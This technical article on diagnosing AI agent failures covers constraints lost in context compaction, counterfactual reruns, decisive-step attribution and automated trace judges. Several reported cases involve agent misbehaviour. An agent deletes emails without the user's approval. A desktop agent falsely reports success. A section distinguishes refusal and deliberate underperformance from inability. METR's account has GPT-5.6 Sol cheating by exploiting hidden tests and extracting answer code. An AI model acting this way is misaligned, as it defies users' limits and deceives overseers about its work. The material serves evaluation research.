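Restoring a fact is less decisive in a more realistic setting. Wang and colleagues asked an agent to suggest emails to delete, but not to act without their approval. After compaction, the agent received a scripted message to carry on, and it deleted emails without permission in 30 of 100 sessions. When the message also restated the constraint, the number fell to 13. Both groups of sessions started from the same summaries and mailboxes, so restating the constraint accounts for the difference, apart from chance.

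Deletions occurred in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary dropped the constraint (37%), compared with two of the 25 where the summary kept it (8%). Comparing sessions before and after compaction gives weaker evidence. The agent deleted nothing in the 100 sessions before compaction, but it had not yet received the message telling it to carry on.

A summary can add things as well as remove them, which may be one reason 13 sessions still went wrong with the constraint restated. In the session that Wang and colleagues reproduce, the summary turned a request for suggestions into a task to delete promotional and spam emails. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) notes that later steps treat whatever a summary contains as established, whether or not it happened. Someone diagnosing such a run should therefore check the summary for false statements as well as omissions. If the original messages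 fit in the model's input limit, replacing the summary with them tests for both at once.

*The Missing Boundary* (2026) separates the effect of losing a constraint from the effect of compaction in general. Agents violated their constraints in 87% of the runs where the compacted history omitted them and in none of the runs where it kept them. Restoring the missing constraint prevented the violation on the same task. Violations occurred only when the agent was able to carry out a forbidden action, so an agent with no tool for deleting emails could lose a constraint against deleting them and do no harm.

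Wang and colleagues also measured how far compliance depends on the constraint being in the input. They gave a model a choice between two responses, one of which followed the constraint, and compared its answers under different inputs. Their measure is:

effective retention = (A − B) ÷ (C − B)

A is the rate of compliance after compaction, B is the rate with the full history but no constraint, and C is the rate when the constraint is added after the summary. Suppose a model complies 65% of the time after compaction (A), 55% without the constraint (B) and 95% with the constraint added (C). Effective retention is (65 − 55) ÷ (95 − 55) = 25%. Missing information accounts for the 30 points between 65% and 95%. In the remaining 5% of cases, the model failed to comply even though the constraint was in the input.

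A restored fact should put back only what the summary dropped. "The customer asked for a refund to her card" does that, but "remember to issue the $412 refund" adds an instruction, so a pass after it wouldn't show that the missing request caused the failure. The safest choice is the customer's original message, word for word.

### When the information was there

*Lost in the Middle* (Liu and colleagues, 2024, cited by Salle and colleagues) found that models generally underuse information in the middle of a long input. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), Laban and Hayashi tested what happens when the information arrives over several turns. They split each of 600 complete instructions, for tasks such as writing code or solving arithmetic problems, into pieces, and a simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. Across 15 models, average performance was 39% lower than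 when the model received the whole instruction at once. Putting all the pieces into one message gave 95.1% of the original performance, so the splitting itself caused little of the drop.

Nothing was removed from the conversation, so by the last turn the model had every piece in its input. Laban and Hayashi attribute the drop partly to models answering too early, filling the gaps with assumptions and then relying on their own wrong answers. The models could still do the tasks in some attempts. Their scores in the best tenth of attempts fell by only 16%, but the gap between good and bad attempts more than doubled.

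In a further test on four of the six tasks, the user repeated information that the model already had.

| What the model received | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| The whole instruction at once | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All the pieces in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per turn, then all of them again in a final message | 66.5 | 76.6 |
| One piece per turn, with all earlier pieces repeated each time | 61.8 | 65.3 |

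Repeating everything in a final message recovered about half of GPT-4o's loss, though some of that gain may have come from the extra attempt the message allowed. GPT-4o still scored 14 points lower than when the same pieces arrived in a single message with no conversation before it. The earlier conversation evidently hurt its performance, so the procedure includes cutting text as well as moving the fact. If the refund agent fails with the request repeated at the end of its input but passes once the long exchange about baggage is removed, the developer should work on keeping inputs short.

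*LLMs Get Lost* tests only for unused information. *Know It, Act on It* (2026) describes a test for agents with a memory that covers both missing and unused information. In its example, an agent recommends a picnic in an open field to a user whose pollen allergy came up in an earlier conversation. The test first adds the original passage of that conversation to the agent's input. If the agent now gives suitable advice, the memory search had failed to return the passage. If the advice is still bad, the test adds a bare statement that the user has a pollen allergy. If that fixes the advice, the agent had failed to extract the fact from the passage. Otherwise, the agent had the fact and didn't apply it.

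Published counts of how often agents fail to use information are hard to compare because their definitions differ. *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory* (2026) counts a wrong answer as a failure to use information if the agent retrieved at least one relevant memory, even if it needed three. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) looks for the supposedly missing information in the agent's earlier context. If that search includes context from before a compaction, it will count information the harness removed as information the agent ignored. Checking whether the input at the failing step contained each needed fact avoids both problems.

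*Mem2ActBench* (2026) found that agents with better memory systems retrieved the evidence but didn't use it in a larger share of their failures. Failure to retrieve the evidence was still the most common error, even in the strongest systems.

### Long tasks and late errors

LOCA-bench tests how well agents perform as the amount of data grows. It has 15 tasks, such as compiling an exam timetable from a course website and emails. Zeng and colleagues kept the instructions the same but increased the information in the environment from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens, with five versions of each task at each size. These are the success rates, in per cent, of three models from late 2025.

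| Model | Input limit (tokens) | 8K | 64K | 128K | 256K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 200K | 96.0 | 65.3 | 34.0 | 14.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 400K | 72.0 | 52.0 | 38.7 | 21.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1,050K | 64.0 | 36.0 | 21.3 | 17.3 |

The benchmark doesn't show whether a model lost information or had it and didn't use it. When a run exceeded a model's input limit, the harness cut the oldest text, so Claude Opus 4.5 may have lost facts it needed. These cuts can't be the main reason Gemini 3 Flash did worse, because its success rate had fallen by two thirds at the 128K size, where its runs averaged 101,000 tokens, about a tenth of its limit.

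Some agents never obtained the information. In one run, an agent had to find certain products in a shop with more than 200. It fetched the first 100, found no match and stopped. No summary or cut-off had removed the other products. More data also means more work, so even an agent that used its input perfectly would have more chances to make a mistake.

Zeng and colleagues also tested ways to shorten the input at the 128K size. Letting the model write code that called the tools and returned only the final result raised GPT-5.2's score from 38.7% to 49.3% and Gemini 3 Flash's from 21.3% to 30.7%. The code can also go through every page of results automatically, so the gain isn't due only to the shorter input. Compaction changed the scores of the three models tested with it by less than 3 points, which is well within what chance could produce in 75 attempts.

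A missing fact is harder to find when a mistake takes many steps to become visible. Hu and colleagues examined 619 failed runs by six desktop agents and found that 78.1% of the errors became apparent three or more steps after the step that caused them, with a median of 17 steps. In one run, the user wanted his usual order from a restaurant. The agent failed to open the order history at step 3 but carried on, and the error became apparent only at step 43, when the agent falsely reported success. By then, the screenshot from step 3 was no longer in the 20-screenshot window.

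An agent can miss an earlier error even when the screenshots from around that error are still in its input. Hu and colleagues had agents take over failed runs at points from 0 to 25 steps after the original error, without telling them that anything was wrong. No agent noticed the error in more than 44.0% of cases at any of these points, including the early ones, where those screenshots were still available. Lengthening the context window alone would probably leave many of these failures unfixed.

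### Why long runs fail even when nothing is lost

A success rate that falls as tasks get longer is not evidence of context loss, because it can fall even when the agent loses no information. For example, an agent might always have complete input and get each step right 99% of the time, from the first step to the last. If the steps are independent and all of them must succeed, its chance of completing n steps is 0.99ⁿ, which is 90% for 10 steps, 61% for 50 and 37% for 100.

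Evidence from real runs is another reason for caution. Mehrotra and colleagues estimated how much information from earlier in the run agents needed to have available in 3,592 software tasks. Agents failed more often on tasks that needed more of this information, but the association was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for run length and task difficulty.

Real steps aren't independent, and the calculation can err in either direction. It is too pessimistic if agents repair some of their mistakes. An agent that repairs half of them would do lasting damage at 0.5% of steps and complete 0.995¹⁰⁰ = 61% of 100-step runs. Hu and colleagues' results suggest that desktop agents repair fewer than half. When agents took over failed runs, with three attempts at each, the best result was a 25.5% success rate.

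One wrong answer can also cause later ones. In one 64-step run of Mehrotra and colleagues' adding task, 19 answers were wrong because an input was missing, and another 26 were wrong because they used an earlier wrong answer. The model added correctly every time. A 99% reliability rate measured only on steps with correct inputs leaves out this second kind of error, so a long run will contain more wrong steps than that rate predicts.

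If the 99% is an average over all the steps of real runs, clustering has the opposite effect and increases the number of perfect runs. In 100 runs of 100 steps, an error rate of 1% means 100 errors. If the errors were independent, about 37 runs would have none. If they came in clusters of 20, they would affect only five runs and leave 95 perfect.

Ordinary errors are also why there should be as many reruns without the restored fact as with it. If the agent with 99% reliability per step makes a random mistake at step 85 of a 100-step run, a rerun of the last 20 steps will succeed 0.99²⁰ = 82% of the time, even if the restored fact was irrelevant.

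## Finding the decisive step and testing the model

Once the evaluation, the tools and the model's input have passed their checks, the remaining questions are at which step the run went wrong and whether the model's error there caused the failure. Researchers define this decisive step differently, so the same run can have different decisive steps under different definitions.

### Three definitions on one run

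In this invented version of the refund case, the airline has added a checker, a second model call that reviews each reply before the harness sends it. A fresh run of the task passes 80% of the time. The last column shows the pass rate of reruns that start right after each step and keep everything up to that point unchanged.

| Step | What happens | Reruns that pass from here |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent searches for the booking under a misspelled name and finds nothing | 80% |
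| 2 | It searches by booking number and finds the cancelled $412 Flex ticket | 80% |
| 3 | It reads the fare rules and notes "Basic fare, no refund" | 50% |
| 4 | It drafts a refusal | 50% |
| 5 | The checker, which has the booking and the rules, approves the draft | 0% |
| 6 | The harness sends the refusal and closes the case | 0% |

The first error is the misspelled name at step 1, which did no harm. The misread fare at step 3 is the earliest error whose correction would have made the run succeed. Failure becomes unavoidable at step 5, because the harness sends whatever the checker approves.

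For the Who&When benchmark, *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines the decisive error as the earliest one whose correction turns the failure into a success. The steps before the error stay as they were, while those after it are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". Taken literally, that last condition makes the first error decisive in every run, because a run with no errors left always succeeds. Even the misspelled name would count. To avoid this, the agent itself has to continue from the correction, making whatever mistakes it normally would. Instead of rerunning the agents, three experts read the Who&When logs and judged what a correction would have achieved, and they were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels.

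TraceElephant's annotators looked for the step at which failure becomes inevitable, so they would blame the checker at step 5.

These differences matter in real runs. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had a language model search 88 Who&When runs for the earliest fault that contributed to each failure. It chose the same step as the human label in 40 runs, an earlier one in 37 and a later one in 11. When it chose an earlier step, that step had usually put a wrong assumption into a plan, and the labelled step acted on that assumption. In most of the 11 runs where it chose a later step, the human label marked a real error that the agents later repaired. Wang and colleagues checked those 11 choices by hand but report no human check of the others, so some of the disagreement may come from the language model's mistakes.

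The right definition of the decisive step depends on what the diagnosis is for. A developer who wants to stop the agent misreading fares needs to examine step 3, and one who wants to know why the checker let the mistake through needs to examine step 5. A diagnosis should state which definition it uses, because either step can be the correct answer.

### Rerunning from the suspected step

A reader of the trace can only guess what would have happened after a correction, but an engineer can measure it with a rerun. The engineer restores the environment and the context to their state just before the suspected step, then runs two groups of continuations, one with the agent's original action and one with a corrected action. In both groups, the same agent then continues with the same settings and without further intervention.

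The unchanged group is essential. Suppose someone suspects the misspelled name at step 1, corrects it and reruns the agent. The agent passes 80% of the time, so the correction seems to have worked. But the agent would pass just as often with the name still misspelled, because going back to an early step gives it a new chance at every later one. Shah (2026) points out in *Causal Agent Replay* that this can make an early, irrelevant step look like the cause.

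In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) measured how often agents recover without help. Their benchmark consists of 62 failed runs of back-office tasks at an online retailer, such as paying compensation for late deliveries. They selected failures that were hard to recover from, yet when they restarted the runs from a random step and kept the original action, 27.7% of the continuations passed.

Now suppose an engineer tests the misread fare in a version of the case without a checker, with 20 reruns in each group.

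| Action at the suspected step | Passed | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Original: "Basic fare, no refund" | 3 | 17 |
| Corrected: "Flex fare" | 14 | 6 |

The pass rate rises from 15% to 70%. Fisher's exact test gives the probability that chance would produce a split at least this uneven. If the correction made no difference, the 17 passes would fall at random among the 40 reruns. The probability that at most three land in the unchanged group is the sum of C(20, k) × C(20, 17 − k) ÷ C(40, 17) for k from 0 to 3, or about 0.0005. An equally uneven split in the other direction is just as likely, so the two-sided p-value is about 0.001.

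The 95% confidence interval for the 55-point difference runs from roughly 25 to 73 points, so the effect's existence is more certain than its size. Six of the corrected reruns still failed, so the agent evidently makes other mistakes, and those failures also need an explanation.

One successful rerun proves much less, because about 15% of unchanged reruns pass anyway. The risk of a misleading pass grows if the engineer tries corrections at several steps. With ten useless corrections and one rerun each, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.85¹⁰ = 80%, and the engineer will be tempted to blame the step corrected in that run. A single failed rerun is also weak evidence against a correction, because even the useful correction in the table fails 30% of the time.

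Both groups of reruns have to start from the same step, because the pass rate of unchanged reruns can vary a lot depending on where in the run they start. In one of Canale and Soulis's examples, none of five unchanged reruns passed from step 34, three of five passed from step 42, and one of five passed from step 43.

### Checking the restart itself

A rerun is informative about the original run only if it starts from the same state. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, tested this with a fixed program in place of a model and tools that failed at random. They saved and restored 24 states, and the restored data matched the saved data exactly. But the continuation differed from the original run in nine states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when they failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had left out the position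 of the random-number generator, which determined when a tool would fail.

All five restored copies of each state agreed with one another, so only a comparison with the original run revealed the problem. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp also saved the generator's position, all 24 states matched. The problem didn't change the final grade in any case, but their program always retried failed calls, and they didn't test how a model would have reacted.

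An engineer can do the equivalent check by replaying the recorded actions up to the suspected step and comparing every tool reply with the original. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, did this for a coding agent and could reconstruct 74% of its runs. They dropped the rest, which printed values that change from run to run.

The correction also has to fit the state of the environment. If the agent has already refunded the wrong card, editing only the transcript to say it refunded the right one creates a situation that could never have occurred. The engineer has to either start the rerun before the refund or change the database to match the edited transcript.

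A step limit can distort the results of reruns that start late in a run, because they can fail simply by running out of steps. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026), a study of models that control robots, gives each run 520 steps and, for this reason, excludes failures that became irreversible after step 420 from one of its analyses. In Shen and colleagues' experiment, 31% of the continuations used up their remaining steps, so some reruns are worth repeating with a higher limit.

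### Failures without a single decisive step

Shen and colleagues restarted their coding agent from many points in each of 47 failed runs and measured how the pass rate changed from one point to the next. They define the decisive step as the one with the largest drop in pass rate. The point of no return is the earliest step from which the pass rate stays, with 95% confidence, at or below 15%. Eight reruns are too few to establish this, because even if all eight fail, the true pass rate could still be as high as 25%. If 24 out of 24 fail, the upper limit falls to about 10%.

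In 17 of the 47 runs, a single drop accounted for at least half of the total loss in the agent's chance of success. In the other 30, the chance fell gradually, so any step picked as decisive would be only one of a series of small losses. The measurement also can't locate the step precisely, even with an average of 331 continuations per run. When Shen and colleagues simulated their full procedure on the measured curves, it recovered the exact step in only 28% of trials.

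Readers of a failed run rarely pick the step where the pass rate dropped most. A human annotator marked an error in 23 of 30 failed runs, but only two of those marks fell on that step. Four AI judges picked it in seven of 188 answers. The drop often came when the agent adopted a wrong diagnosis while reading code. The judges tended to mark the step where the agent stated that diagnosis in full or acted on it. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem, in which a plausible but wrong tool argument sets off error messages and retries that look worse than the original mistake.

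However, a drop in the pass rate only shows how a step compares with the agent's usual behaviour, so it can't reveal an error the agent nearly always makes. If the model misreads Flex fares every time, the pass rate is close to zero from the start and doesn't fall at step 3. Shen and colleagues studied only the 21 of their 150 tasks that the agent passed in two to six of eight attempts. The agent failed another 28 every time. Comparing original and corrected actions still works on tasks the agent always fails, and these are the tasks where a lack of ability is most likely to be the explanation.

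### When several corrections would work

Canale and Soulis describe a 44-step run in which an agent paid compensation for late deliveries but failed because a required email was missing or incomplete. They asked 13 models to each propose one corrected action. Nine rewrote the email at step 43, and seven of those corrections passed in all five reruns, compared with one of five for the original action. Two other models had the agent look up a specific order at step 34. That correction passed in three of five reruns, compared with none for the original action.

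Both corrections appear to help, so the earliest-rescue rule would choose step 34, although the gain was larger at step 43. With only five reruns per group, the evidence for either is weak. Fisher's test gives a p-value of about 0.05 for the email and 0.17 for the lookup. The small sample matters less to Canale and Soulis, who average over 62 runs to compare models, than to someone diagnosing one run. A third model chose the same lookup tool at step 34 but a different order, and passed once in five reruns. A rerun therefore tests only a particular correction, and a step that caused the failure can seem not to matter if the wrong correction was tried there.

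Some attribution methods have rules for choosing among several repairs. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) favours the step that introduced an error over steps that passed it on. In the run with the checker, that would be the misread fare. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) breaks ties in favour of the first point that blocked recovery, which would probably be the checker's approval. Reporting both is more useful to a developer, because either repair would prevent the failure.

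Other failures need more than one correction, because two faults can hide each other. *FALAT* (Rafi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines the target as the smallest set of steps that, if corrected, would produce the right outcome.

The opposite case is a failure that occurs only when two steps both go wrong, such as a misread fare and a careless check. Shah divides responsibility between the steps using Shapley values, which average the effect of each step over every combination of the other steps. In an artificial test case where each of two steps goes wrong 30% of the time, redrawing either one alone cuts the chance of failure by 70 points. Those effects add up to an impossible 140 points, whereas redrawing both steps cuts the chance by 91 points (1 − 0.3²). Shah's method assigned 44 and 45 points to the two steps and almost none to a third, irrelevant step. Shah validated the method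 only on artificial cases with known answers.

### Corrections that give away the answer

If an engineer replaced step 3 with a call that refunds $412 to the customer's card, the rerun would almost certainly pass. It would almost certainly pass if the same call replaced step 1, 2 or 4 instead. Without a limit on what a correction may contain, nearly every step before the end of a run qualifies as decisive.

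A fair correction changes only the suspected error, adds only information the model could have worked out from its input, and leaves the remaining decisions to the agent. Replacing "Basic fare, no refund" with "Flex fare" is fair because the agent still has to apply the rule and make the payment. Canale and Soulis enforce part of this by allowing one replacement action and removing or shortening any free text in it, so that a model can't pass the agent a plan. But they allow actions that complete part of the task, such as the rewritten email. Their score shows that a correction worked, but not that the original action was the root cause.

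Another control is to insert the correction at a step that nobody suspects. Pakhomov and Nijkamp mention a method, REFLECT, that includes such tests along with placebo messages. If "Flex fare" fixes the run equally well wherever it is inserted, the benefit comes from the hint itself, and the test hasn't located the error.

### Positive evidence against the model

A successful correction at step 3 shows that the error there contributed to the failure. The underlying cause may still be the evaluation, the tools or lost context, even if checks on them found nothing wrong, because checks can miss problems. Suppose the model caused 30 of 100 failures, and the checks catch 80% of the other 70. They miss 14, so 44 failures remain, and blaming the model for all of them is wrong 32% of the time.

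Wang and colleagues found an example of misplaced blame in Who&When. A text search of the logs showed that 25 of the 58 Magentic-One runs ended with an answer that no agent had written. The model provider's content filter had blocked a call by the orchestrator, the agent that directs the others, and the harness printed a final answer anyway. The human labels blame an agent in all 25 runs. Some of these labels may be right, because an agent could have ruined the run before the filter blocked the call. Checking them would require rerunning the tasks without the filter interrupting the orchestrator.

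A claim that the model failed should therefore rest on evidence of its own:

1. The recorded input at the step contained everything a correct action required.
2. The tools returned correct results, and the harness carried out the model's calls as written.
3. The grader's reason for failing the run follows from the instructions.
4. The model makes the same error when it receives the same input many times, and when another harness presents the same information.

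For the last item, the engineer sends the recorded input for step 3 to the model 20 times, letting it generate a new action each time instead of keeping the original, and counts how often it misreads the fare. If it does so 18 times, the model consistently mishandles that input. If it does so only once, the model still made the original mistake, but it can usually do the step, and a second attempt or a better checker may be an easier fix than a new model. If the error disappears in another harness that supplies the same facts, it came from the combination of the model and the original harness, as in the crossed comparisons of models and harnesses.

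Repeating the same input can't show whether the problem extends beyond this ticket. In *ProbeAgent*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026) test this by building new tasks that keep the suspected trigger but change the setting. For the refund agent, a new task might involve a hotel with refundable and non-refundable rates. Their system first runs the reference-solution and do-nothing checks on each new task, and a separate agent reviews the task for missing requirements and shortcuts. If they run three or more such tasks and the same error recurs in at least two thirds of them, they classify it as agent behaviour. If it never recurs, they call it task-specific.

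The threshold is easier to reach than it sounds, because the agent gets three attempts at each task and one recurrence is enough for the task to count. An agent that makes the error in 30% of attempts has a 66% chance of making it at least once in three attempts, and so has about a 73% chance of reaching the threshold on three tasks. The classification also applies to the model and harness together, because Huang and colleagues keep both the same in the new tasks. Attributing the error to the model alone would also require changing the harness.

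### Inability, refusal, underperformance and rule-breaking

A model that fails a step 20 times out of 20 may lack the ability, but it may also be refusing the step or doing it badly on purpose. Each of these explanations needs a different test.

| Explanation | What the trace may contain | What to change in a rerun |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacks the ability | Sincere attempts that fail in similar ways | Clearer instructions, worked examples, more time |
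| The model refuses | A statement that it won't continue, or an early stop | The detail that prompts the refusal, at the same difficulty |
| The model underperforms on purpose | Poor work on a step it does well elsewhere | The apparent consequences of doing well, at the same difficulty |
| The model breaks the rules | A result from an exploit or a forbidden shortcut | The environment, with the exploit closed |

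A legitimate pass shows that the model can do the task at least sometimes. Failures, however many, are weaker evidence that it can't, because a better prompt might still bring out the ability. The most careful conclusion from them is that the model didn't do the task under the conditions tested.

Deliberate underperformance is the hardest to detect, because a competent model can make its errors look like honest mistakes. The model's reasoning may show that it failed on purpose, if the provider makes that reasoning available, but a lack of suspicious reasoning doesn't prove the errors were honest. A refusal is usually visible if someone reads the run before counting it as a lack of skill.

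Rule-breaking causes a different problem, because it can count as a pass or a failure depending on how the grader treats it. METR (2026) had this problem when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. METR measures length by how long the task takes a skilled human, so a horizon of 11 hours doesn't mean that the model works for 11 hours. To estimate the horizon, METR gives the model a large set of software tasks, fits a curve to its success rate as the tasks get longer, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%. The tasks take people anywhere from a few minutes to a whole day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

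METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in intermediate submissions to reveal one task's hidden tests, and in another task it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating for GPT-5.6 Sol than for any other public model it had evaluated in the same type of harness. METR's time-horizon estimate depended on how it counted the cheating attempts.

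| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported in METR's summary |

Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three properly, fails two and cheats on five. Its success rate is 30% if the tester counts cheating as failure, 60% if the tester discards those attempts, and 80% if the tester counts cheating as success. Only the first rate is below 50%, so the way the tester treats cheating determines whether the estimated horizon is shorter or longer than these tasks.

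Each way of scoring these attempts measures something different. Counting cheating as failure is reasonable for measuring whether the model will do the work as instructed. It is a sound measure of ability only if the model couldn't have solved those tasks honestly, which nobody has shown. Discarding the attempts is sound only if the remaining tasks are representative, and it left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. Counting the attempts as successes gives the model credit for work it avoided.

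METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. It also notes that the harness's prompts and the wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so even the cheating rate doesn't depend only on the model. METR judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond the state of the art. Some of those scores came from OpenAI, whose communications and legal staff had to approve the report before publication. METR says it changed no conclusions because of their review. Closing the exploits and rerunning the affected tasks would give better evidence of what the model can do, as long as the model didn't find new exploits.

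## How well automated judges read traces

Most of the checks so far need someone to read the trace, which takes time. The three experts who labelled the 184 failures in Who&When spent 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per failure. By contrast, a small language model in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) graded 2,160 agent runs, twice each, for $5.10. A developer with thousands of traces will probably leave most of them to an automated judge, so the judge's accuracy matters.

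Judges do two jobs. In diagnosis, the judge receives a failed run and names the component or step that caused the failure. In grading, it receives a finished run and decides whether the agent did what it should have. A judge can be good at one and bad at the other. For example, it might correctly blame the misread fare when told that the refund run failed, but pass the same run when asked to grade it, because the agent's refusal was polite and cited a rule.

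### Three ways to search a failed run

Research on automated diagnosis largely began with Who&When in May 2025. Of its 184 failed runs, 126 come from teams of agents that a program assembled for each task, and these runs have at most ten steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One and have up to 130 steps. Zhang and colleagues, who created the dataset, tried three ways of showing a run to GPT-4o:

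- **All at once.** The judge reads the whole log and names the responsible agent and the decisive step.
- **Step by step.** The judge reads one more step at a time and stops as soon as it sees a mistake. That step is its answer.
- **Binary search.** The judge decides which half of the log contains the decisive error, then which half of that half, until one step is left.

They ran each method with and without the correct answer to the agents' task. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the judge named the labelled step.

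| Method | Short runs, answer supplied | Short runs, no answer | Long runs, answer supplied | Long runs, no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 12.5 | 13.5 | 5.3 | 3.5 |
| Step by step | 25.5 | 15.3 | 7.0 | 8.8 |
| Binary search | 24.0 | 16.6 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| Random guess | 19.1 | 19.1 | 4.2 | 4.2 |

The paper's headline figure of 14.2% is the average of the four step-by-step results. When the judges weren't given the correct answer, all three methods did worse than random guessing on the short runs. Judges were better at naming the responsible agent. They did this best when they read the log all at once, averaging 53.5%, while random guessing would be right 29% of the time on short runs and 12% on long ones.

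Each method has a weakness. A judge that stops at the first mistake will blame it even if it is harmless, like the misspelled name at step 1 of the refund run. Binary search fails if any of its choices is wrong. A 32-step run takes five choices, so a judge that gets each one right 80% of the time will find the right step in 0.8⁵ ≈ 33% of runs. Reading everything at once avoids both problems, but Zhang and colleagues suggest that the judge then has trouble picking out one detail from a long text.

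Combining two of the methods helped. When the judge first named an agent from the whole log and then went through only that agent's steps, it found the right step in 12.3% of the long runs. The combination used almost nine times as many tokens as reading the log all at once.

### Giving the judge more than the log

Later methods do some of the analysis before the judge answers. Microsoft's *Systematic debugging for AI agents* presents AgentRx, which first converts logs from different systems into a common format. It then generates checks from the tools' definitions and the written policy. Each check has a guard, a condition that determines when it applies. For the refund agent, a check might require the refund to match the booking price, with a guard that applies it only to refund calls. AgentRx runs the checks on every step and lists the violations with their evidence. Finally, a judge uses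 that list to identify the first error from which the run couldn't recover.

The judge also assigns one of nine causes. These include a failed tool, a block by a guardrail and a request that no available tool can fulfil, so AgentRx can attribute a failure to something other than the model. None of the nine covers a wrong reference answer, so someone still has to check the evaluation separately.

On 115 failed runs that people had labelled, AgentRx found the right step 23.6 percentage points more often than judges that had only a prompt. Its advantage was smaller when Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Defa*, ran it on Who&When with three recent models. It found the right step in 36% to 40% of runs, 1 to 7 points more than binary search with the same models. Who&When's open-ended web research may offer fewer policies that AgentRx can turn into checks than customer service does.

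Deng and colleagues' own method, DeFA, traces how information moved through the run:

1. A language model works out the system's conventions, such as how it marks a tool request and its result. A fixed program then uses these conventions to link related steps.
2. The model adds a link wherever a later step uses something from an earlier one, such as a number or a conclusion.
3. It lists the steps that may have broken a requirement of the task.
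4. For each suspect step, it traces where the faulty information came from and whether later steps used, worsened or corrected it.
5. A final call to the model compares the suspects and judges which correction would have turned the failure into a success.

In one Who&When run, an agent retrieved a table of film earnings at step 12. At step 16, another agent used the table to count the films that appeared in two top-ten lists but left out *Demon Slayer*. At step 19, the system answered five instead of six. DeFA linked the three steps, compared the table with the count, and identified step 16 as the error, which matches the human label.

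The links between errors and their effects matter as well as the list of suspected steps. When Deng and colleagues removed those links from the final comparison but kept all the same steps, accuracy fell from 52.7% to 40.2%. Their full results with one model, GLM-5.2, show the percentage of runs in which each method found the right step.

| Method | Who&When | Who&When Pro |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 17.9 | 69.7 |
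| Binary search | 31.5 | 64.3 |
| AgentRx | 38.6 | 68.0 |
| Best other method | 43.5 | 72.0 |
| DeFA | 52.7 | 80.3 |

The failures in Who&When happened naturally, but researchers planted the errors in Who&When Pro. Even the simplest method found 70% of the planted errors, so DeFA's 80.3% is weak evidence of how it would do on a developer's own failures. Who&When Pro also accepts more than one answer for some runs.

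DeFA's 52.7% accuracy on Who&When's 184 runs is the best current result in these studies for finding the exact step of natural failures. Accuracy depends heavily on run length, and was 17.2% for runs of 33 to 130 steps. In 17% of all runs, the labelled step was not among the candidates in the final comparison, so the judge could not choose it. DeFA only predicts whether a correction would have worked; it does not rerun the agent to check.

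Some of the remaining errors may be in the labels, including the labels for the 25 runs that a content filter interrupted, so a perfect diagnosis of those runs might well score below 100%.

### What happens inside a model that names the wrong step

Recent models do fairly well on this task with no special method. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) prompted several of them directly. GPT-5.6 Terra named the right step in 52.4% of short Who&When runs and 35.7% of long ones. Claude Opus 4.8 did best on the long runs, with 39.3%. These percentages match 33 of 63 short runs for GPT-5.6 Terra, and 10 of 28 long runs for GPT-5.6 Terra and 11 of 28 for Claude Opus 4.8. The tests therefore probably covered about half of the dataset, and the two models' results on long runs differ by one run. GPT-5.6 Terra's combined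 accuracy would then be 43 of 91, or 47%, which is close to DeFA's result with GLM-5.2. Deng and colleagues didn't test DeFA with either model, so it is unclear how much the method would add to a stronger judge.

Zheng and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether a model that names the wrong step still has information about the right one. As a model reads a text, each of its layers computes long lists of numbers called activations. Zheng and colleagues recorded the activations of seven small open-weight models at the end of every step. They then trained a linear probe to distinguish decisive steps from the rest. A linear probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. On new runs, the probe's answer was the step with the highest total.

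The probes did much better than the models' own answers. With Qwen 7B, a probe found the right step in 47.6% of short runs, compared with 14.3% for the best of three ways of prompting the model. On long runs, the figures were 28.6% and 7.1%.

Zheng and colleagues call this a "knows-but-won't-say gap", but the comparison doesn't prove that the model knew the answer, because the probe learned from labelled failures and the prompted model had no such training. The probe may have picked up regularities in the labels, for example that decisive steps tend to come early or to belong to a particular agent. The paper doesn't include a classifier that sees only the step number and the agent's name, which would test this. Zheng and colleagues also trained probes at two places in every layer. If they chose which ones to report by their scores on the test runs, chance would have raised the reported scores,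 particularly with only 28 long runs.

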